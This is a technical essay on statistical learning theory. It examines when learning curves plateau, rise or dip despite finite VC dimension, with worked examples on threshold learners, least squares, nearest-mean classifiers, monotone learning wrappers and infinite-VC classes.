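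Schwarze and Hertz, in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, had found the plateau and the drop with the replica method. In their simulations with binary weights, students at low noise levels got stuck on the plateau instead of following the predicted drop. Aubin and colleagues calculate that approximate message passing also stays on the plateau until the number of examples is of order K²N, about K times the number of weights. A practitioner who saw this curve flatten could easily mistake the plateau for the best the class can do.

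Troiani, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models*, ask when fast algorithms can do better than chance. They study first-order methods, such as gradient descent, and use the fact that approximate message passing is the best of these for any fixed number of steps. For a committee machine, a single step gives a better-than-random estimate at any positive α. A parity machine with two perceptrons needs more than π²/4 (about 2.47) examples per input, or 1.23 per weight. Aubin and colleagues had found almost the same figure, 2.48, by solving the replica equations numerically.

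When the parity machine has three or more perceptrons, no number of examples proportional to N is enough for the algorithm to do better than chance. With two perceptrons, the label is correlated with the product of the two weighted sums, and the algorithm can use that correlation to improve step by step. With three, the label is independent of any pair of weighted sums. Opper's student, which considers every weight setting that fits the data, does better than chance at a sample size proportional to N, so the data contain enough information and the obstacle is computational.

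A little extra information can remove the obstacle. Troiani and colleagues analyse a target that adds the square of the first weighted sum to the parity of three. The algorithm learns the first perceptron's direction at 0.575 examples per input. This leaves a parity of two, and the algorithm learns the other directions at the usual 2.47. Their proofs for thresholds above zero assume that the algorithm starts with a small hint about the teacher. Success from a random start is a conjecture, which their simulations with 500 inputs support.

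*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) notes that rigorous results for networks with more than one hidden direction are still scarce, with committee machines as the main exception. It also notes that most known target functions on which fast algorithms do no better than chance, though not parity, depend on precise cancellations, so a small change to the function lets those algorithms learn it.

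## Empirical risk minimisers whose error rises again

The last of the textbook's three claims is that the error keeps falling once it has started to fall. This can fail both below and above the VC dimension d. The least-squares classifier's error rises as m approaches d, peaks at m = N = d, and then falls. Above d, an ERM can still get worse at arbitrarily large sample sizes, even with classification error, a realizable problem and d = 1.

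### A learner that gets worse at every second example

Take the threshold rules again, with inputs uniform between 0 and 1 and a true cut-off of 1/2. The gap between the largest example with label 1 and the smallest with label 0 contains no examples. If no example has label 1, the gap extends to 0, and if none has label 0, it extends to 1. Every cut-off in the gap fits the training set, so an ERM may return any of them. Suppose the learner returns the midpoint when m is even and the left end when m is odd.

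The expected error of the left end is (1 − (1/2)^(m+1))/(m + 1), as in the first section. For the midpoint, let L and R be the distances from 1/2 to the two ends of the gap. The midpoint misses the true cut-off by |L − R|/2, and |L − R| equals L + R minus twice the smaller of the two. L and R each have the mean just given. The smaller one exceeds t only if no example lies within t of 1/2 on either side, which has probability (1 − 2t)^m, so its mean is 1/(2(m + 1)). The expected error of the midpoint is therefore

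(1 − (1/2)^m) / (2(m + 1)).

| Examples (m) | Cut-off returned | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left end | 0.375 |
| 2 | midpoint | 0.125 |
| 3 | left end | 0.234 |
| 4 | midpoint | 0.094 |
| 10 | midpoint | 0.045 |
| 11 | left end | 0.083 |
| 100 | midpoint | 0.0050 |
| 101 | left end | 0.0098 |

For all large m, the error alternates between about 1/(2m) at even m and 1/m at odd m, so it nearly doubles with each step from an even to an odd number of examples. The learner fits every training set perfectly, the class contains the true rule and m is far above d, so this case meets all the textbook conditions. The learner's error stays below 1/(m + 1), the one-inclusion bound for d = 1, at every sample size. A practitioner who trained on 100, 200 and 300 examples would see a smooth decline, because all three sizes are even.

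Larger classes allow larger swings in error. In the earlier example with 1,000 possible inputs and d = 10, one ERM had an error of 0 and another had an error of 0.01. If a learner switched between them, its error would alternate between these values for nearly a thousand examples.

### A rise without a trick

A standard learner such as an SVM can also get worse with more examples on the same class, not only a contrived one that checks whether m is even. On the number line, an SVM puts its cut-off halfway between the closest two examples with opposite labels. Suppose that if it has seen only one label, it gives that label to everything.

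Suppose there are four possible inputs:

| Input | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.499 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.499 |

After a few examples the learner has almost certainly seen 0 and 1, so its cut-off is 0.5 and it labels all four inputs correctly. If it then sees 0.75, the cut-off moves to 0.375 and it mislabels 0.4 until it has seen that input too. Seeing 0.4 first does no harm, because the cut-off moves to 0.7, which is still below 0.75. The expected error is therefore about 0.001 × (0.999^m − 0.998^m), plus (1/2)^m for the possibility that all the examples have the same label.

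The error is 0.5 after one example, 0.001 after ten and 0.00002 after twenty. It then rises to 0.00025 at about 690 examples, twelve times its earlier minimum, before falling again. If the two rare inputs have probability p each, the second peak comes at about 0.69/p examples and has a height of about p/4, so one can place the rise at any sample size by choosing p. The rise is small in absolute terms because the general bounds for d = 1 allow only a small error at 690 examples. Still, someone who needed a very low error rate would do better with twenty examples than with several hundred.

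### Risk monotonicity

Loog and colleagues defined precisely what it means for a learner never to get worse with more data. The risk is the expected loss on new data, where the loss can be any measure of how bad a prediction is. For a given distribution and sample size m, a learner is locally monotonic if its risk, averaged over training sets, is no higher with m + 1 examples than with m. Nobody knows the distribution in practice, so they also require this to hold for every distribution on a given set of possible examples. A learner is weakly monotonic if it meets this requirement at every sample size from some N onwards, and globally monotonic if N is 1.

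Weak monotonicity with N near d is the natural way to state the textbook's claim that error keeps falling. The alternating learner isn't weakly monotonic for any N, and neither is the one-dimensional SVM, because a smaller p always moves the rise in error to a larger sample size.

Some learners do pass the strictest test and never get worse on average as the sample grows. One fits the mean of a normal distribution with known variance to bounded data, and the part of its loss that depends on the sample is exactly proportional to 1/m. Another is a classifier that memorises its examples. It gives a repeated input the label that was most common for that input in training and gives every other input a default label, so it learns nothing about inputs it hasn't seen.

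### One rare example that spoils the fit

The main lemma in Loog and colleagues' paper concerns a problem with two possible examples, a and b, where a has a very small probability q. Most training sets contain only copies of b. The learner then fits b, and its loss on a is the same whether there are m examples or m + 1. When a training set contains a single a, which happens with probability of about mq, the learner compromises between the two and does worse on b, which is nearly every test case. Here, the damage means the learner's loss on b after training on one a and m − 1 copies of b.

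One more example raises the chance that the training set contains the rare a by a factor of (m + 1)/m. It also adds a copy of b, which reduces the damage. If the damage falls by less than that factor, the expected loss rises for small enough q. The full lemma has another term for losses that are not zero when the learner fits b perfectly.

Their theorem applies this to linear models without an intercept, trained with the squared, absolute or hinge loss. The squared loss is the square of the difference between prediction and target, and the absolute loss is the absolute value of that difference. The hinge loss, which SVMs use, is zero for a point on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. If the possible inputs include a small ball around the origin, none of these learners is weakly monotonic for any N.

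The proof for squared loss moves the input of b towards zero while keeping its target fixed. Copies of b then have almost no influence on the slope, because changing the slope barely changes the prediction at b. The error caused by a copy of a therefore hardly shrinks as more copies of b arrive, and the expected loss rises. The same happens more abruptly with the absolute loss, since one copy of a determines the slope completely as long as the copies of b have less total weight. For the hinge loss, Loog and colleagues give the two points opposite labels and show that the solutions match those for the absolute loss. In all three proofs, the distribution that makes the loss rise depends on the sample size.

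### The two-point problem in numbers

In one of their examples, data point a has input 1, data point b has input 1/10, and both have target 1. The model is a line through the origin, so its only adjustable number is the slope. A slope of 1 fits a and a slope of 10 fits b. Suppose a has probability 0.001.

With one example, the learner sees b with probability 0.999 and chooses slope 10. Its squared loss on a is then 9² = 81, which contributes 0.999 × 0.001 × 81 to the average. If it sees a instead, it chooses slope 1, and its loss on b is 0.9² = 0.81, which contributes 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.81. The average loss is therefore 0.0817.

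With two examples, the chance that exactly one of them is a is 0.002, twice the chance of drawing a with one example. The best slope for one of each is 1.1/1.01, or about 1.09, and the loss on b is 0.794, only slightly below 0.81. The contribution from training sets that contain a therefore rises from 0.0008 to 0.0016, while the contribution from those without a falls by only 0.0001. The total is now 0.0824.

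The expected loss keeps rising, from 0.087 at ten examples to a maximum of about 0.096 at around 70. It then falls to 0.079 by 1,000 examples and approaches 0.074, the loss of the best slope. Because the loss recovers, Loog and Viering distinguish this behaviour from dipping, where more data makes a learner permanently worse. They also distinguish it from peaking, because this kind of rise can occur at any sample size and has no link to the capacity of the model.

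With the absolute loss, the learning curve can rise repeatedly. Suppose a has probability 0.1. The learner chooses slope 1, the better of the two, if at least one in eleven of its examples is a, and slope 10 otherwise. With eleven examples it needs a single a, which it gets with probability 0.69. With twelve it needs two, which has probability 0.34, so the expected loss jumps from 0.838 to 0.869. The chance of choosing slope 1 then grows with m until the next multiple of eleven, after which the learner needs another a and the chance drops again. Loog and Viering report a later proof that the curve for this fixed distribution goes up and down forever.

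Regularisation is a common remedy, but it doesn't always help. When a has probability 0.01, plain least squares on the two-point problem is monotone, but adding a small ridge penalty of 0.01/m makes the loss rise for some sample sizes. Loog and colleagues also computed the curve for a line with an intercept on a problem with three possible examples and found that the loss rises there too, although they could not prove a general result for that case.

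### Why the theorem does not settle the matter

The textbook's sentence is about classification error, which can behave differently from the losses in the theorem. If we read the targets in the two-point problem as labels, both points are labelled +. Least squares always chooses a slope between 1 and 10, so its prediction is positive for both points and the classification error is zero from the first example onwards. Yet the squared loss rises by more than a sixth over the first 70 examples.

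The problem also falls outside the textbook's conditions because no line through the origin passes through both points. If one did, a single example would determine the slope and the loss would be zero from then on. The theorem is therefore a warning about ERMs in general and does not by itself refute the sentence about the VC dimension. The threshold examples do refute the claim of a continuing decline, because they use classification error and a realizable problem.

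### An argument that ERMs are monotone

Li and colleagues (see the first section) reach the opposite conclusion for deterministic ERMs over finite classes or classes of finite VC dimension. The alternating learner is a counterexample, since it is deterministic and its class has VC dimension 1. The SVM example also contradicts the finite case, because thresholds can label its four inputs in only five ways, so a class of five rules is enough.

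Their argument begins with the function F_m(ε), which they define as the probability that the learner's error exceeds the approximation error by at most ε. If F_m(ε) never fell for any ε as m grew, the learner would indeed be monotone. But they then replace this probability with the value that VC theory guarantees,

F_m(ε) = 1 − 4(2em/d)^d · exp(−mε²/32),

where e is 2.718. They set it to 0 wherever the formula is negative, and to 1 once ε reaches the largest possible excess. The formula does rise with m, so the average error that it implies does fall, but the alternating learner's real F_m goes up and down above the formula.

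The guarantee is also very loose for the thresholds in one of their experiments. With d = 1, the formula gives no information until m is about 280. At 10,000 examples, their largest sample, it still can't guarantee an error below 0.19 at any confidence level, although the learner's actual error is about 0.0001.

Their measured curves do fall, but for a reason unrelated to d. Their threshold learner puts its cut-off at the smallest example with label 0, the right end of the gap. Its mistakes all lie between the true cut-off and its own, and each new example either leaves that interval unchanged or shrinks it. So its error can't rise on any sequence of examples, and therefore can't rise on average. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) calls this pattern a consistent monotone rule, which selects a region that contains none of the examples and can only shrink.

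Their experiment with conjunctions, rules such as "x₁ is 0 and x₃ is 1", uses a similar learner, which deletes conditions much as the earlier learner on N bits removed bits from its subset. It errs only on positive inputs that its formula still rejects, and deleting conditions can't add to them. The simulated average error fell in 96% of the comparisons between successive sample sizes. The few rises must come from the random draws, since the expected error for a fixed target can't rise. Testing the general claim would require learners whose expected error can rise with more data.

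### Can a good learner be monotone?

The left-end threshold learner shows that some classes have an ERM that never gets worse. In their 1996 book on pattern recognition, Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi called a learning rule "smart" if its expected error never rises as the sample grows, whatever the distribution. A rule is universally consistent if, under every distribution, its error approaches the Bayes error, the lowest error any rule can achieve. They conjectured that no universally consistent rule is smart.

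*A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error* (Pestov, 2021) disproved the conjecture for two labels. The difficulty appears in rules that divide the inputs into cells and take a majority vote in each. If the cells are fixed, the error never rises. But to approach the Bayes error in general, a rule has to split its cells as data accumulate, and a split can raise the error.

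Suppose a cell contains three examples and 5% of its inputs have label 1. A majority vote of the three has an expected error of 0.0565. Now split the cell into two equal halves with three examples each, where 10% of inputs have label 1 in the first half and none do in the second. The expected error is 0.1224 in the first half and zero in the second, which averages to 0.0612. The learner has twice as many examples, but its predictions are worse. The best prediction is label 0 in both halves, so the split can't reduce the lowest achievable error, and it makes a mistaken majority for label 1 more likely.

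Pestov's rule avoids this by splitting a cell only when a separate block of examples shows that both labels are common enough in it. It takes the votes from a fresh block and keeps its old predictions between updates. The blocks have to be large enough that the gain from a larger vote outweighs the risk of a mistaken split. Pestov proves that such sizes exist but gives no explicit formula for them.

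### Converting any learner into a monotone one

*Monotone Learning* (Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general solution, a method that turns any classification learner into one whose expected error never rises under any distribution. Comparing rules on held-out examples does not guarantee this. Suppose a learner trains on a small part of the data and then on a larger part, and keeps whichever rule does better on held-out examples. Those examples can be misleading, and if the new rule is worse, any chance of choosing it raises the expected error above that of the old rule. Never switching would avoid this increase but would also prevent any improvement.

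They solve this by making the learner slightly worse on purpose and reducing this handicap as the data grow. With two labels, the method works as follows.

1. Divide the examples into blocks of 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, with a final block of the same size as the one before it. Ignore any examples left over.
2. Start with the rule that the original learner returns without any data.
3. For each block in turn except the first and the final one, train the original learner on all the earlier blocks. This gives a candidate.
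4. Test the current rule and the candidate on the new block. For each of them, count the errors of the rule and of its opposite, which reverses every label, and take the lower number. Switch to the candidate only if it wins by a clear margin.
5. On the final block, compare the chosen rule with its opposite and keep the better one, tossing a coin if they tie.
6. With a small probability, 1/(2√n) for a final block of n examples, ignore the result of step 5 and toss a coin between the rule and its opposite.

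The last step is the handicap. Tossing a coin between a rule and its opposite gives an expected error of exactly 1/2, whatever the rule. That would help a rule with an error above 1/2, so step 5 compares the rule with its opposite. Bousquet and colleagues prove that choosing the better of the two has an expected error of at most 1/2, and that this error never rises with more examples. So the coin toss never lowers the expected error, and reducing its probability can only help.

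When the block size grows from n to 4n, the probability of a coin toss falls by 1/(4√n), from 1/(2√n) to 1/(4√n). The margin in step 4 ensures that the probability of switching to a worse candidate is also at most 1/(4√n). Each bad switch raises the error by at most the difference between 1/2 and the current rule's error, and each avoided coin toss lowers it by at least that much, so the expected error can't rise.

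The resulting learning curve has steps because the learner changes only when there are enough examples for another block, at 9, 37, 149, 597 and 2,389 examples, and ignores the extra examples in between. When applied to the alternating threshold learner, the method trains the candidates on 1, 5, 21, 85 and 341 examples. These numbers are all odd, so the method would receive only the worse of the two cut-offs.

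### What monotonicity costs

Bousquet and colleagues prove that the new learner's expected error with m examples is at most that of the original learner with some number of examples between m/30 − 1 and m, plus a term of order √(log m/m). With their constants for two labels, the extra term is above 1 at m = 1,000, so the bound guarantees nothing there. At a million examples the term is about 0.04, and the last candidate has trained on about 87,000 of them.

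The guarantee is a worst case, but the coin toss alone sets a floor on the expected error. With a million examples, the toss has a probability of about 0.001 and adds about 0.0005 to the expected error. The left-end threshold learner is already monotone and has an expected error of 0.000001 at that size. For a class that is easy to learn, the conversion can therefore make the error hundreds of times larger to remove rises that may be tiny. The extra 0.0005 hardly matters if the best possible error is 0.2.

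Some earlier methods with a similar structure had weaker guarantees. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019) switches to a model trained on more data only if a statistical test on validation data favours it. The resulting curve is monotone with high probability, and on MNIST's handwritten digits the method made the wrong choice in less than 1% of decisions. Viering and Loog note that it sometimes learns more slowly than the original learner, and ask whether monotonicity always slows learning. *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (2020) gives a wrapper that needs no separate validation data. If the losses also satisfy the Bernstein condition, its guaranteed rate is no worse than usual.

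A learner can be monotone and still learn quickly. For thresholds, the left-end learner is monotone and its error falls like 1/m. For classes of finite VC dimension in general, Bousquet and colleagues leave open whether a monotone learner can achieve the best rate of order d/m on realizable problems. Their converted learner isn't an ERM either, because the coin toss sometimes makes it return a rule that contradicts its training set. They also leave open whether every learnable class has at least one monotone ERM. The textbook's claim is much stronger, since it concerns every ERM, and it already fails for the SVM with d = 1.

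## Classes that do not contain the target: no decline, or a lasting rise

In the previous section's classification examples, the error rose at some sample sizes but always tended to zero. That depended on the class containing a perfect rule and on the learner fitting its training set. If the class has no good rule, the error may never fall. If the learner minimises something other than its number of mistakes, the error can rise and stay high, even when the VC dimension d is 1 or 2.

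### A target that every linear classifier gets half wrong

In the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, an example has two inputs, each +1 or −1, and its label is + if they are equal and − if they differ. Let all four input combinations be equally likely. The class consists of the linear classifiers through the origin, so its VC dimension d is 2.

Reversing the signs of both inputs reverses the sign of the weighted sum, so a linear classifier through the origin always gives opposite labels to x and −x. The target gives them the same label. The classifier therefore gets one of the two right, and its error is exactly 1/2 (with a coin toss for inputs on its boundary). Every rule in the class has this error, so the learning curve is a horizontal line at 1/2.

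The same happens in any number of dimensions if x and −x are equally likely and have the same label. One such target is the parity function on 100 bits, the product of 100 inputs that are each +1 or −1. The parity functions and the linear classifiers through the origin both have d = 100 on these inputs, but the error drops at about 100 examples with the parity functions and never drops with the linear classifiers.

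Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David allow for this, because their "must" applies only when the approximation error is zero, and here it is 1/2. But a practitioner doesn't know the approximation error in advance and would use the learning curve to help find it.

The result also depends on the exact class. If the classifier has an intercept, it can cut off one corner of the XOR square and classify three of the four corners correctly. The VC dimension is then 3 and the best error is 1/4.

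An ERM would make no training errors until well past d, after which its training error would climb towards the validation error of 1/2. A classifier through the origin is right about an example exactly when its weighted sum for the input, multiplied by the label, is positive, so the learner only needs the product of label and input. Under a symmetric target, this product is equally likely to be x or −x, just as if the label were a coin toss. If the inputs are 100-dimensional and come from a continuous distribution, Cover's count then implies that a perfect fit is likely up to about 200 examples and very unlikely soon after. At 10,000 examples, even the best classifier almost certainly gets more than a third of its training set wrong.

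### Dipping

Loog and Duin (2012), in *The Dipping Phenomenon*, describe learners that do best at a finite sample size and then get permanently worse. In their simplest example, the inputs lie on a line, with one class in a single cluster and the other in two clusters, one on each side of the first class. The learner is the nearest-mean classifier, which averages the training inputs of each class and gives a new input the label of the closer average.

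Suppose the middle cluster is centred at 0 and the outer ones at −1 and 1, all normal with standard deviation 0.25, and the classes are equally common. With one example of each class, one average is near 0 and the other is near −1 or 1. The cut-off falls about halfway between them, so the learner gets the middle cluster and one outer cluster mostly right, and its error is 0.29. With more data, examples from the two outer clusters average out to about 0, so both class averages approach 0. The cut-off then runs through the middle cluster, and the error approaches 1/2. With n examples of each class, the error is roughly 1/2 − arctan(2/√n)/(2π).

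Loog and Duin measured such curves at training set sizes from 2 to 4,096, averaging over 1,000 repetitions. Fisher's linear discriminant and logistic regression dipped as well. Quadratic discriminant analysis, which can draw curved boundaries, dipped on a variant of the problem.

The lowest point of the curve can come after the start. In their second example, one class is a cluster in the plane and the other is a ring of radius 20 around it. With few examples, the average of the ring's examples is far from the centre, and the learner assigns most of the ring to the central class. As that average moves inwards, the learner classifies closer to half of the ring correctly, but the boundary eventually begins to cut into the central cluster. The error is lowest at 16 examples. Changing the radius moves this minimum, but the VC dimension of linear classifiers in the plane remains 3.

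### An error near 1

The error can end up much worse than chance. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) studies linear classifiers chosen to minimise a convex loss instead of the number of mistakes. Convex losses such as the hinge, squared and logistic losses are standard because they are usually easy to minimise, while finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in general.

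Their counterexample has four points on a line. A share ν of the data lies at 1 and −1 with the "wrong" labels, − at 1 and + at −1. The rest lies at a small distance M from 0, with + at M and − at −M. Labelling positive numbers + and negative numbers − gives an error of only ν. But the loss at the nearby points hardly depends on the classifier's orientation, while getting the distant points wrong adds much more loss. For every convex loss with a negative slope at zero, moving from a score of zero towards the opposite orientation lowers the total loss whenever M is below ν/(1 − ν). The minimiser then labels all the nearby points wrongly, and its error is 1 − ν.

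The learning curve is easy to compute for a learner that fits a line through the origin by least squares. Let ν = 0.01 and M = 0.005. The slope has the same sign as the sum of input times label over the training set. Each nearby example adds 0.005 to this sum and each distant one subtracts 1, so one distant example outweighs 199 nearby ones. A small training set usually contains no distant examples, so the learner chooses the better of its two rules, but a large one almost always contains enough of them to make it choose the worse rule.

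| Examples (m) | Nearest mean, three clusters (d = 2) | Least squares, four points (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| 2,000 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Best rule in the class | 0.27 | 0.01 |

An ERM would approach the bottom row in both columns, with the same classes and the same data.

Ben-David and colleagues also show when the damage is limited. Suppose the inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin, and some linear classifier correctly classifies all but a fraction ν of the data with a margin of at least 1/B. Minimising the hinge loss over weight vectors of length at most B then gives an error of at most (B + 1)ν. With a margin of 0.1 and ν = 0.01, the bound is 0.11. No convex loss can guarantee an error below half the hinge bound, and for losses such as the squared hinge loss, the worst-case error grows with the square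 of B. In the four-point example, the margin is 0.005, so the hinge bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

### What dipping needs

According to Viering and Loog, dipping can occur only if the class is misspecified and the learner optimises something other than the error that the learning curve measures.

The second condition follows because, for finite d, an ERM's expected error converges to the approximation error, and no rule in the class can have a lower error. The curve may rise on the way, but it never falls below its limit. Loog and colleagues point out that dipping therefore can't explain the ERMs in the previous section that get worse on the loss they minimize.

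Minimising a reasonable convex loss may not find the best rule, even when that rule is linear. Ben-David and colleagues state that minimising any convex loss whose slope at zero exists and is negative finds a perfect linear rule if there is one. This holds for the hinge loss, which falls to zero only when every point is on the correct side. The squared loss also has a negative slope at zero, but Loog and Duin note that Fisher's discriminant, which is closely related to least squares, sometimes fails to separate classes that a linear rule could separate.

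This failure can produce dipping on a realizable problem. Suppose the input is 0 with label − (probability 0.1), 0.4 with label + (probability 0.4) or 1 with label + (probability 0.5). Any cut-off between 0 and 0.4 classifies perfectly. The learner uses least squares to fit a line with an intercept to the labels, coded as −1 and +1. With unlimited data the line is 0.12 + 1.03x, which is positive at all three inputs, so the learner always predicts + and has an error of 0.1. A steeper line would separate the classes, but its value at input 1 would be far above 1, which the squared loss penalises. With ten examples the expected error is only about 0.07, because a training set with two or more examples of label − nearly always gives a perfect cut-off.

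So the error may rise permanently even if the class contains a perfect rule, depending on whether the loss leads the learner to that rule. This example does not contradict the textbook's claim, but only because the learner is not an ERM.

### Dipping on real data

Loog and Duin left open whether dipping occurs outside artificial problems. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, looked for it in learning curves for common classifiers on tabular data. They repeated each measurement on 25 splits of the data and called a curve dipping if its error at the largest training size was significantly higher than at some smaller size. On 72 curated data sets, without rescaling the features, 7.1% of the curves dipped.

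The 7.1% is not far above the 5% of false positives that their test allows in the worst case, although their correction for multiple comparisons is strict and probably keeps the real rate lower. They also warn that a curve might recover if it were longer. So the figure is safer to read as the share of curves that ended above their minimum than as proof of permanent decline.

The differences between learners are more convincing. Yan and colleagues found that 58% of the curves for support vector machines with a sigmoid kernel were non-monotone or non-convex, compared with 1.5% for decision trees. Most of the monotonicity violations for the sigmoid-kernel machines were dips. The nearest-mean classifier dipped on real data too. Rescaling the features did not reliably reduce dipping, since one common method raised the share of dipping curves to 8.5% and another lowered it to 6.3%. All the learners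 used default settings, so tuning might remove some of the dips.

Another 5.9% of the curves were flat. But a flat curve in this database is not necessarily near chance level, because a learner may have reached its final error on an easy data set by the smallest training size, 16 examples.

### Reading a curve that stays near 1/2

A validation error near 1/2 may still fall with more examples, as with parity functions below d examples, or it may never fall, as with the symmetric target. The learner may also have found its best rule with fewer examples, as the nearest-mean classifier does, and the height of the curve doesn't distinguish these cases.

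Training error is the most useful extra evidence if the learner is an ERM. The best rule in the class makes at least as many training mistakes as the ERM. Since the best rule doesn't depend on the sample, its training error estimates the approximation error, as an opinion poll estimates a vote. If an ERM gets 20% of 250 training examples wrong, the approximation error is at least 12% with 95% confidence, whatever the VC dimension. A high approximation error can come from mislabelled examples as well as from a poor class, and more data will remove neither.

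A training error of zero is harder to interpret. For the symmetric target with 100 inputs, it is the usual result up to about 2d examples. It can't continue indefinitely for a class of finite VC dimension, because an ERM that keeps fitting larger training sets perfectly must eventually predict well. With d = 10, if an ERM's test error is still 1/2 after about 110 examples (11d), the problem can't be realizable. A curve that is still flat slightly past d is much weaker evidence of this.

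Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David warn that a large training error may come from a bug, or from a search that failed to find the best rule in the class. For convex problems one can check whether the search reached the minimum, and for others one can try several random starting points. Even a successful search may have minimised the wrong quantity. In the three-cluster example, the nearest-mean classifier gets about half of a large training set wrong, but trying every cut-off on the same data would find one with an error of about 0.27. Loog and Duin ask whether practitioners should also tune the training-set size by cross-validation. That would detect a dip, but changing the learner would give a better rule.

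If the error stays at 1/2 with the original class but falls with a richer one, the original class was the cause. For XOR, adding the product of the two inputs as a third feature creates an easy linear problem, and the error falls. If the error also stays at 1/2 with the richer class, the result means little, because the larger VC dimension may require more examples. With 100 inputs, adding all the products of pairs raises d from 100 to 5,050.

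The textbook's other remedy, a smaller class, can help with parity functions if the hidden subset is small, but not with the symmetric target, because every rule in the full class has an error of 1/2 on it.

Knowledge about the target can be enough to rule out a class without any data. For example, if a label records whether two measurements have the same sign, reversing both signs leaves the label unchanged but flips the prediction of a linear classifier through the origin, so no such classifier can match the target.

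Without such knowledge, it can be impossible to tell whether a decline will come. Fifty random strings of 100 bits are almost certainly linearly independent, and if they are, labels from a random parity function have exactly the same distribution as 50 coin tosses. No test on those 50 examples can distinguish the two cases, although the decline is about 50 examples away with the parity function and will never come with coin tosses.

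## Nearest neighbours and classes of infinite VC dimension

For many classes of infinite VC dimension, there are learners whose error falls quickly. When the VC dimension d is infinite, every training set has fewer than d examples, so according to the textbook sentence the error would never start to fall.

The one-nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the label of the closest training example. If we train it on any k distinct points with any labels, it reproduces those labels. The class of rules it can return therefore shatters every finite set of points, so d is infinite. Unless the same input appears with two different labels, the method makes no training errors, so it is an ERM for this class.

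Suppose the inputs form two equally likely clusters, one for each label, and the gap between the clusters is wider than either cluster. Any training example from a new input's own cluster is then closer to it than every example from the other cluster. The nearest-neighbour rule therefore errs only when all m training examples come from the other cluster, so its expected error is 2^(−m). This is 0.5 with one example, 0.25 with two and about 0.001 with ten. Each example after the first halves the error, so the learning curve has no flat stretch at the start.

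The same rule has very different learning curves on other distributions. For inputs uniform between 0 and 1 with a cut-off at 1/2, once it has seen both labels it makes the same predictions as the earlier threshold learner that returns midpoints, so its error after m examples is about 1/(2m). On 1,000 equally likely points that are all equally far apart and have random labels, it can only memorise, and its error takes about 700 examples to halve.

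### What is lost without a finite VC dimension

If the VC dimension d is finite, a learner can guarantee an error of at most d/(m + 1) after m examples on every realizable problem. If d is infinite, the class shatters sets of km points for every k, so the no-free-lunch argument gives a lower bound of 1/2 − 1/(2k) on the guaranteed error. Since k can be arbitrarily large, no learner can guarantee an error below 1/2 at any sample size. We can therefore conclude from a long enough flat stretch at 1/2 that a problem isn't realizable only if d is finite, because with infinite d some realizable problem keeps the learner's error near 1/2 at every sample size.

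The bad problem in this argument changes with m. Devroye proved a stronger result, which Devroye and Lugosi restate, with a single distribution that does not depend on m. For any learning rule and any sequence of positive numbers a₁, a₂, … that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution on which some classifier has zero error but the learner's expected error is at least min(a_m, 1/2) for infinitely many m.

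For example, suppose one point has probability 1/2, a million points share probability 1/4, a trillion share 1/8, 10^18 share 1/16, and so on. A fair coin toss determines each point's label. Any learner is wrong half the time on points it has not seen, so its expected error, averaged over the coin tosses, is at least half the probability of the unseen points. This lower bound is 0.25 after ten examples, 0.22 after a million and 0.12 after a trillion. Making the later groups larger slows the decline further, and they can be arbitrarily large.

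To get from the average over coin tosses to one fixed labelling, let A be the average error on unseen points at sample size m. No labelling can have error above 2A on these points, because 2A is their total probability. At least a third of the labellings must then have error A/2 or more, since otherwise the average would be below A. This holds at every m, and if each of infinitely many events has probability at least 1/3, then infinitely many of them happen with probability at least 1/3. Some single labelling therefore has error at least half the average at infinitely many sample sizes.

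The error still tends to zero on each of these distributions if the learning rule is universally consistent. Charles Stone showed in 1977 that such rules exist, including nearest-neighbour rules that use more neighbours as the data grow. Without further assumptions, though, nobody can say in advance how much data the decline will take.

### Three possible rates

Infinite d does not always mean slow learning. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) worked out how fast the error can fall when the distribution stays fixed and m grows. A single learner must achieve a given rate on every realizable distribution, but the constants may depend on the distribution. An exponential rate, for example, means an expected error of at most C·e^(−cm) for some such constants C and c. They also count a problem as realizable if the class contains rules with error arbitrarily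 close to zero, even if no rule reaches zero.

"A Theory of Universal Learning" proves that for every class with at least three rules, the best rate is exponential, of order 1/m, or arbitrarily slow. Finite classes have an exponential rate, because a rule with error ε fits all m examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, and the learner has only finitely many wrong rules to eliminate.

For infinite classes, the rate depends on a game between a learner and an adversary. In each round, the adversary shows the learner a point, waits for a prediction and then announces the opposite label. The only restriction is that some rule in the class must fit all the labels announced so far. A Littlestone tree maps out the adversary's moves. Each node is a point, with a branch for each of its two possible labels leading to the next point, and for each finite path, some rule in the class fits the labels along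 it. If the class has an infinite Littlestone tree, the adversary can force a mistake in every round forever.

Threshold rules on the real line have such a tree. The adversary starts with 1/2, moves to 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the label, and keeps halving the interval that contains the cut-off. If the inputs and cut-offs are whole numbers, the game ends. As in the earlier sections, numbers below the cut-off have label 1, so once a number gets label 0, the cut-off can't be above it and only finitely many rules remain.

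A simple learner achieves the exponential rate for whole-number thresholds. It predicts 1 everywhere until it sees a label 0, then puts its cut-off just above the largest example with label 1. Let p be the probability of the largest input below the true cut-off that has positive probability, and q the total probability of the inputs with label 0. The learner can err only if it hasn't yet seen that input or hasn't seen a label 0, so its expected error is at most (1 − p)^m + (1 − q)^m.

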